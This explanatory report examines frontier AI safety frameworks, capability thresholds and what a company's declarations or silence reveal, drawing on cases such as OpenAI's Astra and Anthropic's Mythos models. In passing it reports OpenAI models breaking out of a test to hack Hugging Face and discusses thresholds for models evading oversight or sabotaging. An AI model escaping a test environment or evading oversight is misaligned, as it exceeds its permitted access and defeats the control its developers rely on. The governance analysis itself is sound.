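# What an AI company's silence about dangerous capability thresholds reveals

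## What is a capability threshold, and what does it mean to declare one crossed?

Frontier AI companies build AI models at or near the limit of what such models can currently do. Several of them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, publish a safety framework, which is a policy that names dangerous abilities a model might acquire and the stronger safeguards the company will adopt in response to each. A capability threshold is the level of ability at which the framework requires those safeguards. A company declares a threshold crossed when it tells the public that a model has reached that level, or that the company will act as if it had.

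Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023, and OpenAI followed that December. At an international summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to write their own, and four more joined later. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, the research organisation that introduced the idea, compares twelve published frameworks, nine of which contain capability thresholds. The dangers they most often cover are help with biological weapons, cyberattack, and the automation of AI research. Companies began writing these documents voluntarily, but California now requires large developers to publish one.

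### The if-then form

Most frameworks rest on a conditional promise. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) gives the example of a developer that promises tighter security, deployment controls and real-time monitoring if a model proves able to help novices make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The developer can make this promise years before it has a model that would trigger it.

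Companies use capability thresholds mainly because nobody knows in advance when a given ability will arrive. According to *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, the companies' own industry body, a concrete trigger helps them avoid paying for safeguards that no model yet needs or adding them too late. Nuclear engineers can often estimate risk from past failure rates, but AI developers have no such record for catastrophes that have never happened, so they watch for the abilities that would make one possible.

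The Forum also distinguishes what a model can do from whether the company can safely release it, or train it further, once safeguards are in place. Declaring a threshold crossed is a claim only about what the model can do, so a company can make that declaration and release the model on the same day without contradicting itself, provided its safeguards are ready.

What a company must do after declaring a threshold crossed depends on the level. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels. A model at the "High" level needs adequate safeguards before release. A model at the "Critical" level also needs them during development, and the framework calls for halting further development until OpenAI has worked out what safeguards would be adequate.

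### Three thresholds in plain words

A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold for biological weapons if it gives a person with basic technical training meaningfully more help in making a known biological or chemical threat than the tools available in 2021 would have given.

The Critical threshold for cyberattack, for example, is much higher. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains for lay readers that a model at this level, with the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

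Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), AI models reach the threshold for automated AI research if they could replace all of the company's research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold is also reached if AI progress has doubled in pace, to two years' worth of progress in one year, for reasons that plausibly include the automation of research. Doubling the pace of progress is a stricter condition than doubling each researcher's productivity, because twice the productivity need not produce twice the progress.

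Somebody has to decide whether the evidence meets each threshold's description, because no test directly measures "meaningful" help or "many" well-protected systems.

Companies also define their thresholds differently. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares the leading developers' cyber thresholds and finds that OpenAI's depend on what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's depends on how much extra harm one would expect from it. The same ability can therefore meet OpenAI's High threshold but not Google DeepMind's. If two companies have equally capable models and only one declares a threshold crossed, both may be applying their own rules correctly.

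### From test result to public statement

OpenAI's framework sets out one version of the path in some detail. (The text dates from April 2025, and OpenAI was rewriting it in August 2026, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.)

OpenAI starts with automated tests, which it runs before release on every model within the framework's scope. For each test, it sets in advance a score that would suggest the model may have reached a threshold. The testers try to bring out the most the model can do, which is called elicitation. They use a version of the model that rarely refuses dangerous requests and connect it to the best supporting software they have. Even so, OpenAI treats the result of any single round of testing as a lower bound on what people may later get the model to do.

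The results then go to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI's own leaders, in a Capabilities Report. The panel can decide whether the model has crossed the threshold or ask for deeper evidence, such as laboratory studies or attempts by human experts to get dangerous help from the model. A high score alone does not decide the outcome, because the panel makes a "holistic judgment" on all the evidence, including the quality of the tests. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), an outside assessment, faults the framework for not giving the criteria the panel will apply.

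If the panel finds that a model has crossed a threshold, it reviews a second document, the Safeguards Report, and recommends release, more testing or stronger protections. OpenAI's leadership, overseen by a board committee, accepts or rejects the recommendation. Work on safeguards can begin earlier, when a model looks likely to cross a threshold, so new protections sometimes come before any formal finding.

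The last step is publication. For major releases, OpenAI commits to publishing the scope of its testing, the results in each category of danger and its reasons for going ahead, with redactions where it thinks them necessary. Developers usually put this in a "system card", a document released with a new model. The process can be quick. In August 2026, OpenAI concluded that a model might have reached a threshold and announced it the next day.

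Because declaring a threshold crossed takes so many steps, a model can have a dangerous ability without the company declaring it. The tests may have missed the ability, the panel may have found the evidence too thin, the leadership may have disagreed with the panel, or everyone involved may know but not have announced it. Here, a model has "reached" a threshold if it has the ability in question, whether or not anyone at the company has established this, because the danger comes from the ability itself.

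Outsiders see little of this process. Companies often rely on private tests, which makes it hard for a third party to verify a crossing, as Anterola and colleagues point out. Bengio and colleagues found in early 2026 that outside assessments of whether developers follow their frameworks were still limited, partly because no standard external audit existed. For most people, the company's own statement, or the lack of one, is the main evidence.

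### Four things a company can do

A company can plainly declare that a model has crossed a threshold, as OpenAI did on 1 September 2026 when it announced that its model Astra met the Critical threshold for cyberattack.

A company can also make a precautionary declaration, meaning it cannot rule out that a model has crossed a threshold and will act accordingly. OpenAI had done this for the same model a few weeks earlier. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers did something similar in 2025, applying stronger safeguards to new models because further testing might have shown that the models had crossed a threshold. A precautionary declaration is weaker evidence than a plain one that a model has crossed the threshold, since some of these models will turn out to be below it.

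A company gives an all-clear when it explicitly states that it assessed a model and found it below a threshold. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) contains one for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which the company had assessed as High rather than Critical. That assessment is both a declaration that the model crossed the High threshold and an all-clear for the Critical one. A claim that a company has or has not declared a threshold crossed is therefore incomplete unless it names both the model and the threshold.

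Or the company can do none of these things, which is full silence.

An all-clear and full silence are both non-declarations, since the company has not announced a crossing, but only in an all-clear does it claim that its model fell short of a threshold. When OpenAI placed GPT-5.6 Sol below Critical for cyberattack capability, it claimed to have tested the model against a written standard and found that it fell short. Later evidence could prove that claim false. Anthropic also tests its models for cyber ability, but its framework has had no cyber threshold since the February 2026 version, as Anterola and colleagues note. The absence of a declared cyber crossing under that framework is therefore not a test result. A list of companies that had declared a critical cyber crossing by July 2026 would show "no" beside both names and hide this difference.

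### How silence can count as evidence

Bayes' rule is the standard way to work out how far a piece of evidence should change a belief. It is simplest in terms of odds, meaning the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 25% is odds of 1 to 3. The rule is:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds before the evidence comes in, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false.

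Suppose a father thinks his daughter has a 25% chance of failing her driving test. She has promised to text him. He thinks there is a 90% chance she will text within an hour if she passes, but only a 40% chance if she fails. The hour goes by without a text. The probability of silence was 0.6 if she failed and 0.1 if she passed, so the likelihood ratio is 6. His prior odds of failure, 1 to 3, become 2 to 1, and he should now put the chance that she failed at about 67%.

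Now suppose that her phone is flat four days out of five, regardless of how the test went. Silence then has a probability of 0.92 if she failed and 0.82 if she passed. The ratio drops to about 1.12, and the father's estimate of the chance that she failed rises only from 25% to about 27%, because the silence now has a common explanation unrelated to the result.

The same arithmetic applies to an AI company. The claim is that its model has reached a given threshold, and the evidence is that the company has not declared it. What an outsider should conclude depends on how probable silence is if the model has reached the threshold and how probable it is if the model has not. If companies always declared a crossing, an outsider could treat silence as proof that the model was below the threshold. If companies were equally likely to stay silent in either case, the ratio of the two probabilities would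 be 1 and silence would carry no information.

The difference between an all-clear and full silence matters here too, but both are non-declarations and can first be treated together. A company whose model is below the threshold will almost certainly not declare a crossing, apart from an occasional precautionary declaration. The denominator of the ratio is therefore close to 1, so the ratio can hardly rise above 1. If an outsider knows only that the company has made no declaration, that may be reassuring or uninformative, but it is not bad news.

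Full silence, in which a company neither declares a threshold crossed nor gives an all-clear, can be evidence that its model has crossed the threshold. The strength of that evidence is the probability of silence if the model is above the threshold divided by the probability of silence if it is below. If companies with models below the threshold usually give an all-clear, silence is rare among them and the ratio can be well above 1. The ratio also depends on how often companies with models above the threshold declare it crossed or mistakenly give an all-clear, because both make silence less common among them.

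## What do the safety frameworks oblige a company to say?

How much weight to give a company's silence depends partly on what the company has promised to say. Outsiders can ask why a verdict is missing if the company has promised one on every threshold, but they should expect silence from a company that has promised nothing, whether or not its model has crossed a threshold.

The main frameworks differ a great deal in what they oblige a company to say. Anthropic and Meta promise to publish a finding on the models they release. OpenAI promises to publish one for major releases. Google says only that it will aim to inform governments, and only in a narrow set of cases.

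### What each company must publish

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect on 8 July 2026, requires the company to publish a Risk Report every three to six months covering every model it has released. Each report must discuss whether the company believes it has crossed the policy's thresholds. Anthropic therefore cannot stay completely silent about a released model for much more than six months without breaking its own rules. It may redact parts of the report, but it must disclose that each redaction exists.

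The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, make the final decision. They then share it with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board. Anthropic must also bring in an outside reviewer if a report covers a model past the research-automation threshold and the public version leaves out too much for readers to judge the risk. That duty begins only once Anthropic itself concludes that the model has crossed the threshold. The trust can request a review at any time.

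In its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, now in its second version, Meta promises a "preparedness report" in connection with each release of a frontier model. In the report, Meta must rate the model's risk before safeguards as "critical", "high" or "moderate or lower", and give reasons. The Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk assign the rating. Since "moderate or lower" is an all-clear, Meta has to give either that or a declaration. The framework sets no deadline beyond "a timely manner".

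Meta's "critical" rating, however, depends partly on safeguards. A model can earn it by enabling an attack that nobody could otherwise carry out, if Meta cannot reduce the risk in the planned deployment setting. If Meta finds a safeguard that works, the same model no longer qualifies on those grounds. So when Meta does not rate a model critical, it is partly making a claim about its safeguards.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, calls its main thresholds Critical Capability Levels. Google aims to share information with government authorities if a model has reached one of these levels and poses "an unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety". This clause does not cover a model that has reached a level if Google believes it has made the model safe. The framework contains no promise to tell the public. Google has published test results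 with its major models, but it could stop without violating the framework.

The table compares the four frameworks. OpenAI's entries come from its April 2025 text.

| Framework | Who decides | What the company promises to disclose | Unreleased models | What follows a crossing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Its view on each threshold, every three to six months | Covered if they add significant risk from misalignment or automated research | The company's own planned safeguards; stricter measures are recommendations for the whole industry |
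| OpenAI, April 2025 | Leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | Test results and reasoning for major releases | Covered if an internal agent substantially advances the frontier | High: safeguards before release. Critical: safeguards during development too |
| Google, version 3.1 | An unnamed "governance function" | Information to governments if a serious risk remains | Safeguards for research automation and misalignment, but not for misuse | A documented safety argument before release, and a recommended level of security |
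| Meta, version 2 | Chief AI Officer and Director of Alignment and Risk | A risk rating with each release | Regular assessments, with summaries to authorities "as appropriate" | High: safeguards before release. Critical: safeguards before further development too |

### Models the public never sees

A company can use a model internally for months before releasing it, or never release it at all. The promises are weaker here.

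Anthropic's framework goes furthest. The company must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks than the models it has already analysed, either from automated research or from misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend. At a minimum, its Risk Reports must cover any internal model that it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. The 30 days start when the company makes its determination, rather than when the model acquires the ability. Anthropic would not have to publish an analysis of an internal model that was much better at designing biological weapons but no more dangerous in those two areas.

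Google requires its main capability assessment before a model's first external deployment. Its deployment safeguards against misuse, such as for biological weapons or cyberattacks, apply only to external use. Its safeguards for research automation and misalignment also cover "high-risk" internal uses, such as having a model automate AI research, because a model used this way could do serious damage without reaching a customer.

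Meta regularly assesses the risks of using its models internally, but it sends its report to the authorities and not to the public. OpenAI's framework covers some agents that only its own staff use, but its promise to publish applies to major releases.

Of the four companies, only Anthropic promises to tell the public anything about an unreleased model, and only for two dangers. An outsider can therefore infer little from a company's silence about such a model.

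### Proof, doubt and expectation

Even when a company has promised to report crossing a threshold, the threshold's wording determines how sure the company must be before it has anything to report.

Suppose a company thinks there is a 40% chance that its model has crossed a threshold. If its framework treats the threshold as met whenever the company "cannot rule out" the ability, which might mean any probability above 5%, the company must declare that the threshold is met. If the framework requires positive proof, which might mean a probability above 80%, the company can stay silent and keep its promise. If the company is honest, an outsider can infer from its silence that its estimate is at most 5% under the first framework, but only that it is at most 80% under the second.

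The cautious wording thus makes silence more informative, at the price of weaker declarations.

Anthropic has used both kinds of wording. In October 2024 it began to require a positive argument that each model was far enough below the thresholds. Under the version of its policy in force in May 2025, Anthropic could release a model only if the model's abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds or the company had put stronger safeguards in place, so doubt was enough to require action. Under Anthropic's current policy, the research-automation threshold is met "if we determine" that certain conditions hold, so doubt alone does not meet it.

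The same policy keeps the lower standard of proof for sabotage. That threshold is met once it is "plausible" that widely trusted AI systems could carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely. Because the standard of proof varies by threshold, outsiders have to interpret Anthropic's silence about each one separately.

Google also mixes standards. It has a lower tier of thresholds, called Tracked Capability Levels, for significant but less severe harm. A model reaches one of them when it understands its own situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that Google "cannot rule out" the model significantly undermining human control. Google's threshold for accelerating AI research is much harder to meet. Google must already have used the model to speed up AI development and, as a result, raised the pace of progress substantially above historical rates.

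Anthropic's version of that threshold can be met earlier, because it applies when the company either observes or expects a doubling in the pace of progress. If both companies were confident of such a doubling within six months, Google could truthfully say that its threshold had not been met, but Anthropic could not. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic relied on the word "expect" in November 2026, when it declared the threshold met on the basis of future models.

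### Numerical limits

A numerical threshold seems to leave less room for judgement. Meta uses one in its cyber tests, which start with simple "capture the flag" challenges. In each challenge, the model has to break into a vulnerable system and find a string of text that a tester has hidden there. Meta measures how often the model succeeds when it has ten tries. If the figure is below 75% in every category of challenge, Meta concludes that the model's cyber risk is "moderate or lower".

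This alarm is fairly sensitive. If the tries are independent and equally hard, a model that succeeds on 13% of single tries will succeed at least once in ten tries about 75% of the time, since 1 − 0.87¹⁰ ≈ 0.75.

A model that sets off the alarm gets a provisional rating of "high", and Meta will not deploy it in that setting until it finishes harder tests, one of which checks whether the model can break into a realistic corporate network without triggering any standard alerts. The rule therefore requires caution while the risk is uncertain, without anyone having to decide that the evidence is worrying enough. However, Meta must publish a report only in connection with a release, so outsiders may never hear about the provisional rating.

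The numerical limits in xAI's framework of August 2025 measured how a system behaved with its safeguards switched on. To meet the limit for biological and chemical weapons, a system had to answer fewer than one in twenty restricted queries. Another limit required a dishonesty rate below one half on a test called MASK. A highly capable model that reliably refuses dangerous requests would meet the first limit, and so would a model too weak to help anyone. If a company promises only to stay within limits like these, it can report that it has done so while revealing almost nothing about what its model can do.

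### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic made the first prominent precautionary declaration on 22 May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections it called AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3. The threshold concerned help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons for people with basic technical training. Anthropic had not concluded that the model had crossed this threshold, but it could no longer clearly rule that out, as it had for every earlier model.

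The ASL-3 protections include classifiers, AI systems that screen users' requests and the model's answers for dangerous content. Anthropic also pays outsiders to find ways around its safeguards, controls which trusted users are exempt from the screening, and guards the model more tightly against theft.

The "sufficiently far away" wording made this announcement likely. If the rule had required proof that the model had crossed the threshold, Anthropic could have released it with the old safeguards and kept testing, and the public might never have learned of the company's doubts.

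That wording became harder to apply as the models improved. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed a threshold for automating the work of entry-level AI researchers. It added that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult" and that doing so required more subjective judgement than it would like. Anthropic therefore published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, similar to what it would have had to publish if the model had crossed the threshold. It had promised to do this for every future model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5.

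Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced the whole policy with version 3.0, which introduced the regular Risk Reports. These improve on the earlier system because Anthropic has to publish its reasoning whether or not it decides that a model has crossed a threshold. But outsiders also lost the earlier requirement that Anthropic act if it could not show that a model was safely below the threshold for research automation.

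### Acting as though a threshold had been crossed

Anthropic made another precautionary declaration in August 2026, according to a news story carried by the trading platform Webull. It said it was acting as though its models had crossed the threshold of being able to significantly help people make, obtain or use chemical or biological weapons. It did not say that they had crossed the higher threshold of being able to replace the scarce experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind.

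Anthropic concluded that an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5, had met the threshold for known weapons but not the one for new weapons, yet it put protections in place for both, gentic.news reports. An outsider who saw only the finding on new weapons would have thought there was no cause for concern. The extra protections suggest that Anthropic thought the question was close enough to justify some expense.

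gentic.news argues that the difficulty of measuring such abilities biases companies towards concluding that a model has not crossed. This is plausible where a threshold requires proof. Showing that a model can do the work of a world-leading weapons specialist would take elaborate and possibly dangerous experiments, and a company that has not done them can say that it lacks the evidence. The site suggests intermediate warning levels, which a company could declare on weaker evidence. Google's Tracked Capability Levels are a partial example.

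### When the threshold itself moves

A company can also change a threshold to avoid having to declare that a model has crossed it. Anthropic revised two of its thresholds in 2026, on 26 May and 8 July, and its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a section on each.

The May revision changed the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. The old threshold covered AI that could "significantly help" the relevant people, while the new one covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Under the current text, a model crosses the threshold if a well-funded team could use it to design and deploy a weapon from start to finish, when the team would otherwise have needed to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. Anthropic made the change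 to "better track the threat model of concern".

This revision changed what Anthropic was required to say. The Next Web reports that, in the company's own assessment, its models may give significant help to the relevant people but do not meet the new threshold. Under the old wording, saying that they may give such help would have been close to a precautionary declaration.

The new threshold could still be the better one, because "significant help" is vague and a well-funded team can get some help from many sources, whereas replacing a specialist would remove a real obstacle. But a simple list of declared crossings would not have shown the change, because the entry for new weapons would have been "no" both before and after it.

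Anthropic changed the research-automation threshold several times. In March 2025 it separated the automation of entry-level research from a dramatic acceleration of progress. Version 3.0, in February 2026, described the acceleration as two years of 2018–2024 progress in one year. In April, Anthropic explained that it meant progress in AI itself, not researchers' productivity.

The July revision dealt with a harder case, in which AI tools dramatically speed up research but something else, such as a shortage of computing power, slows it down, so that the overall pace stays the same. Anthropic decided that this would not count as crossing the threshold. It wants the threshold to mark the start of rapid self-improvement, in which AI speeds up AI research and so produces still better AI. It argues that there may be good reason to expect a steady overall pace to stay steady. The company admits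 that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

The argument is reasonable if the danger is a runaway acceleration. But under this rule a company could rely on AI for much of its research without having to declare that it had crossed the threshold, as long as AI could not yet replace all its researchers at a competitive cost. Someone worried about how much a company depends on AI systems it cannot fully check would learn little from its silence.

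In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi expects that if a leading company's model technically crosses a threshold in a way that seems harmless, the company will change the threshold or find another way to ignore the crossing. The blogger also expects companies to act as if a threshold had been crossed when a model is obviously risky but technically falls short. On this view, outsiders should take safety frameworks seriously but not literally. The blogger would still prefer companies to honour a threshold even when they think a particular crossing should not count.

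If that prediction is right, when a company makes no declaration, outsiders learn mostly that it does not think its model is dangerous. That is useful if they trust the company's judgement, but companies wrote thresholds down in advance partly so that outsiders would not have to trust it.

Anthropic's board must approve each new version of its safety framework, and the company must publish it, with a list of the changes, by the day it takes effect. Readers of the list can see that a threshold has moved, but not whether a particular test result prompted the move. Not all revisions raise the thresholds. In April 2026, Google added Tracked Capability Levels, which take effect at lower levels of danger than its existing thresholds.

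### If a rival ships first

Several frameworks also let a company relax its safeguards because of what its competitors do.

OpenAI's April 2025 framework allows it to lower its requirements if it confirms that another developer has released a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI must publicly acknowledge the change, judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

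Google has a looser version. When it decides whether a model's remaining risk is acceptable, it may consider what other public models can do and how well their makers protect them. Google reasons that releasing a model probably adds little risk if similar ones are already available with few safeguards. It can also accept weaker security than it recommends if that security matches what others apply to similar models. Google's framework does not require the company to announce when it relies on this reasoning.

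Anthropic went further in version 3.0 and stopped promising to meet its strictest standards on its own. It now presents them as recommendations for the whole industry, alongside a more modest plan for itself. It argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research and influence the outcome.

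Anthropic still commits to delaying development if it has, or will imminently have, a model that crosses the research-automation threshold, and it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The delay would last as needed until Anthropic can make a strong case that it has contained the catastrophic risk. It also still requires both its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust to approve the Risk Report if a decision to go ahead rests largely on the argument that competitors create the same risks anyway.

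*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, cautiously accepts the change. GovAI thinks it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it will not follow in practice. It adds that whether the change does more good than harm will depend on how Anthropic carries it out and how other companies react.

If two developers release similar models with weak safeguards, each can cite the other's release to argue that its own model adds little to the existing danger. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the rival is meant to prevent this, but Google's clause has no such condition.

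These clauses relax the safeguards, not the thresholds. Google defines its misuse thresholds by the extra harm a model could cause compared with a world without generative AI, so a competitor's release does not bring Google's own model back below a threshold. Meta likewise compares its models with what people could do without general-purpose AI. A company would be misapplying either framework if it declared its model below a threshold because competitors' models have the same capability.

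### Companies without a framework

Many developers have made none of these promises. GovAI counts eleven companies that have adopted similar frameworks since Anthropic published the first, for a total of twelve. Twenty companies promised to write one under the Seoul agreement, so by that count at least eight had not done so, and other developers never signed the agreement.

A company that has published no threshold breaks no promise by saying nothing about dangerous abilities. It may never have tested for them, and nobody can say what result would have required an announcement. Its silence is therefore about as likely if the model has a dangerous ability as if it doesn't (a likelihood ratio close to 1), so outsiders should judge the model by other evidence, such as independent tests or its similarity to models whose developers have declared such abilities.

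The same is true of a company that has a framework but no threshold for the danger in question, as with Anthropic and cyberattack.

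## What does a company lose and gain by declaring?

Safety frameworks leave a lot to the company's judgement, so the company's incentives matter too. A company that expects to lose by declaring a threshold crossed has more reason to keep testing in the hope of a different result than one that expects to gain. OpenAI's model Astra is the best-documented case, because OpenAI published some of what it gave up by being cautious.

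### What Astra cost OpenAI

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cyberattack. It based this on a few days of internal testing and on expert opinion. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules. It also told the White House that it planned to delay the release. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, an official confirmed that OpenAI had done so voluntarily.

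Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described the costs. The company had stopped reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run of this kind was still on hold, and did not restart until 28 August. OpenAI had also begun monitoring its models much more closely, which took extra computing power equal to roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored. (Inference means running a model to produce output.)

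That 20% applies only to the inference that OpenAI monitors. If OpenAI monitored half of its inference, its total inference bill would rise by about 10%. The company did not reveal what share it actually monitors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

On 1 September, OpenAI declared that Astra met the Critical threshold. In expert-led tests, the model had found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and used them to run commands on the computer running the browser. It had also combined several flaws in a well-protected operating system to turn an ordinary user's access into full control.

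OpenAI released Astra two days later, 27 days after its first announcement. Nobody outside the company knows how much of that time was delay, because OpenAI had not published a release date. At first, only a small group of testers could use Astra's most advanced cyber abilities. OpenAI warned other customers that the safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company also monitors all customer use in which Astra operates software tools, at "significant compute cost".

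Some of these burdens did not come from Astra's abilities. OpenAI links the two-week pause to a July incident in which other OpenAI models broke out of a test and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. In response to the August finding about Astra, OpenAI added stricter security for work on the model and monitoring of all its tool use.

Most of the burden came from the required safeguards, not from telling the public. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards for a Critical model whether or not the company announces the finding, so a company that followed its own rules would need them even if it kept quiet. But keeping quiet also lets a company skip the safeguards without anyone outside noticing. Announcing a crossing makes them harder to skip, and it exposes the company to the reactions of customers, competitors and governments.

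### What OpenAI gained

OpenAI gained some reputation for candour. The Next Web reports that Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called the pause a positive sign. Andrew Freedman of the AI safety group Fathom thought the effort looked genuine, though he expected that how long it lasted would depend on market pressure. Anthropic, usually the more openly cautious company, had just argued that its safeguards were good enough that it didn't need to slow down.

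The declaration also advertised the product. OpenAI said publicly that Astra could break into well-protected systems without human guidance, and two days later released it as the most capable model it had broadly deployed. Both OpenAI and Anthropic were heading towards stock market listings, so investors as well as customers were listening.

A company that warns of danger may also gain influence over the rules. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) describes a briefing in which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for tools to coordinate the pace of development across companies and countries. Such coordination could make everyone safer, but it would also constrain OpenAI's competitors. *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) points out that large American companies are warning of risk just as cheaper Chinese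 models reduce their commercial advantage.

Finally, a company that has warned people is harder to blame if something goes wrong. *No news is good news* (2016), a paper in the RAND Journal of Economics, models firms that investors can sue for hiding bad news. This threat leads them to disclose bad news early. Investors then treat silence as a favourable sign, because a firm with bad news would have been afraid to hide it. The same reasoning could apply to an AI company if it expects that hiding a crossed threshold would be discovered and would seriously harm the company.

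OpenAI published figures for some of what it lost by declaring, but nobody has measured the gains. Even if a company benefited from declaring, it may have declared for other reasons.

### Claude Mythos Preview and the charge of exaggeration

On 7 April 2026, four months before the Astra announcement, Anthropic announced that it would not make its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, generally available, largely because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. No threshold required Anthropic to publicise this dangerous ability. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) explains in a footnote that the decision did not stem from the company's safety framework, so the restriction was not a declaration. The same document concluded that catastrophic risks remained low.

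Anthropic instead offered the model to organisations that maintain important software. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and more than 40 other organisations also received access. Anthropic promised them up to $100 million in free usage, after which they would pay. It also invited other AI companies to help set industry standards. By June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws and that about 150 more organisations would join, so announcing that a model was too dangerous for general release had not put customers off.

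*Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos*, published by Neowin, reports the accusation from OpenAI's chief executive. Altman runs a competitor, but independent critics had doubts too. Marcus's *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* quotes an expert who complained that outsiders could not evaluate the model and suspected Anthropic of "planting seeds in the hype garden".

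Some outsiders did get to test the model, including the UK government's AI Security Institute, which ran it on a simulated 32-step attack against a corporate network. The attack would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model was the first to finish the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model. However, the simulated network had no active defenders and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so the institute could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended system. OpenAI's Critical threshold is about such systems, so this test could not show whether Mythos Preview would have met it.

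*Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, reviewed the public evidence and separated two skills that Anthropic had mentioned together. The first is exploiting a known flaw. Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests, mostly of this skill, and estimated that Mythos Preview was around seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months.

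The evidence was weaker for the second skill, finding flaws. Serious flaws recorded by 21 notable organisations rose to 262% above their 2025 level in May, but Anthropic had paid for a great deal of searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. In curl, which is heavily checked software, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

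So Anthropic was right about a leap in exploiting flaws, but it may have overstated the leap in finding them. Altman could also be right that the warning was marketing, since a company can use a true warning to sell a product.

### The opposite charge

Other critics think that AI companies understate danger. *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims* examines some of the companies' earlier claims that their models lacked dangerous capabilities. As part of its argument that its models lacked dangerous cyber abilities, OpenAI said they did not do well enough on professional-level hacking challenges. But its Deep Research system solved 70% of them, and OpenAI did not say what score would have been worrying. Google DeepMind's low scores did suggest that its models were safe, but the company did not say what result would change its mind either.

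Companies can also understate danger by mistake. OpenAI was not monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face. According to Constantin, Pachocki said this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do.

The charges of exaggeration and understatement may both be correct, because they concern different kinds of statement. The first is mostly about product announcements, where an impressive danger helps the company, and the second is mostly about statements that a model is below a danger threshold, where admitting danger would bring expensive duties. In April 2026, Anthropic publicised a cyber ability that its framework did not cover, while concluding that the same model fell below its research-automation threshold. It admitted that it held this conclusion "with less confidence than for any prior model". One would expect this pattern if incentives shaped what companies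 emphasise, though it does not prove bias.

An outsider should therefore read silence differently depending on the danger. If companies like to boast about a dangerous capability, a company that says nothing about it probably doesn't have it. Silence is much less reassuring when companies prefer to play the danger down.

### Several audiences at once

When an AI company declares a threshold crossed, everyone hears the same announcement. Investors may see a valuable product where officials see a threat.

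Officials can seriously damage a company's business. On 12 June 2026, three days after releasing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic received a US government order to keep them from all foreign nationals. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company complied by shutting off both models for every customer. *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) describes widespread frustration among customers. The government did not publish the order, so it is unclear how far Anthropic's own warnings prompted it. Still, any company deciding whether to announce a dangerous ability now knows that a government can take its product off the market within days of its release.

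*Simultaneous Signalling to the Capital and Product Markets* (Gertner, Gibbons and Scharfstein, 1988) models a firm that needs to raise money and knows more about its prospects than outsiders do. Investors and a competitor both watch how the firm chooses to finance itself. A firm with good prospects wants investors to notice, because they will then offer better terms, but it doesn't want the competitor to notice and move into its market.

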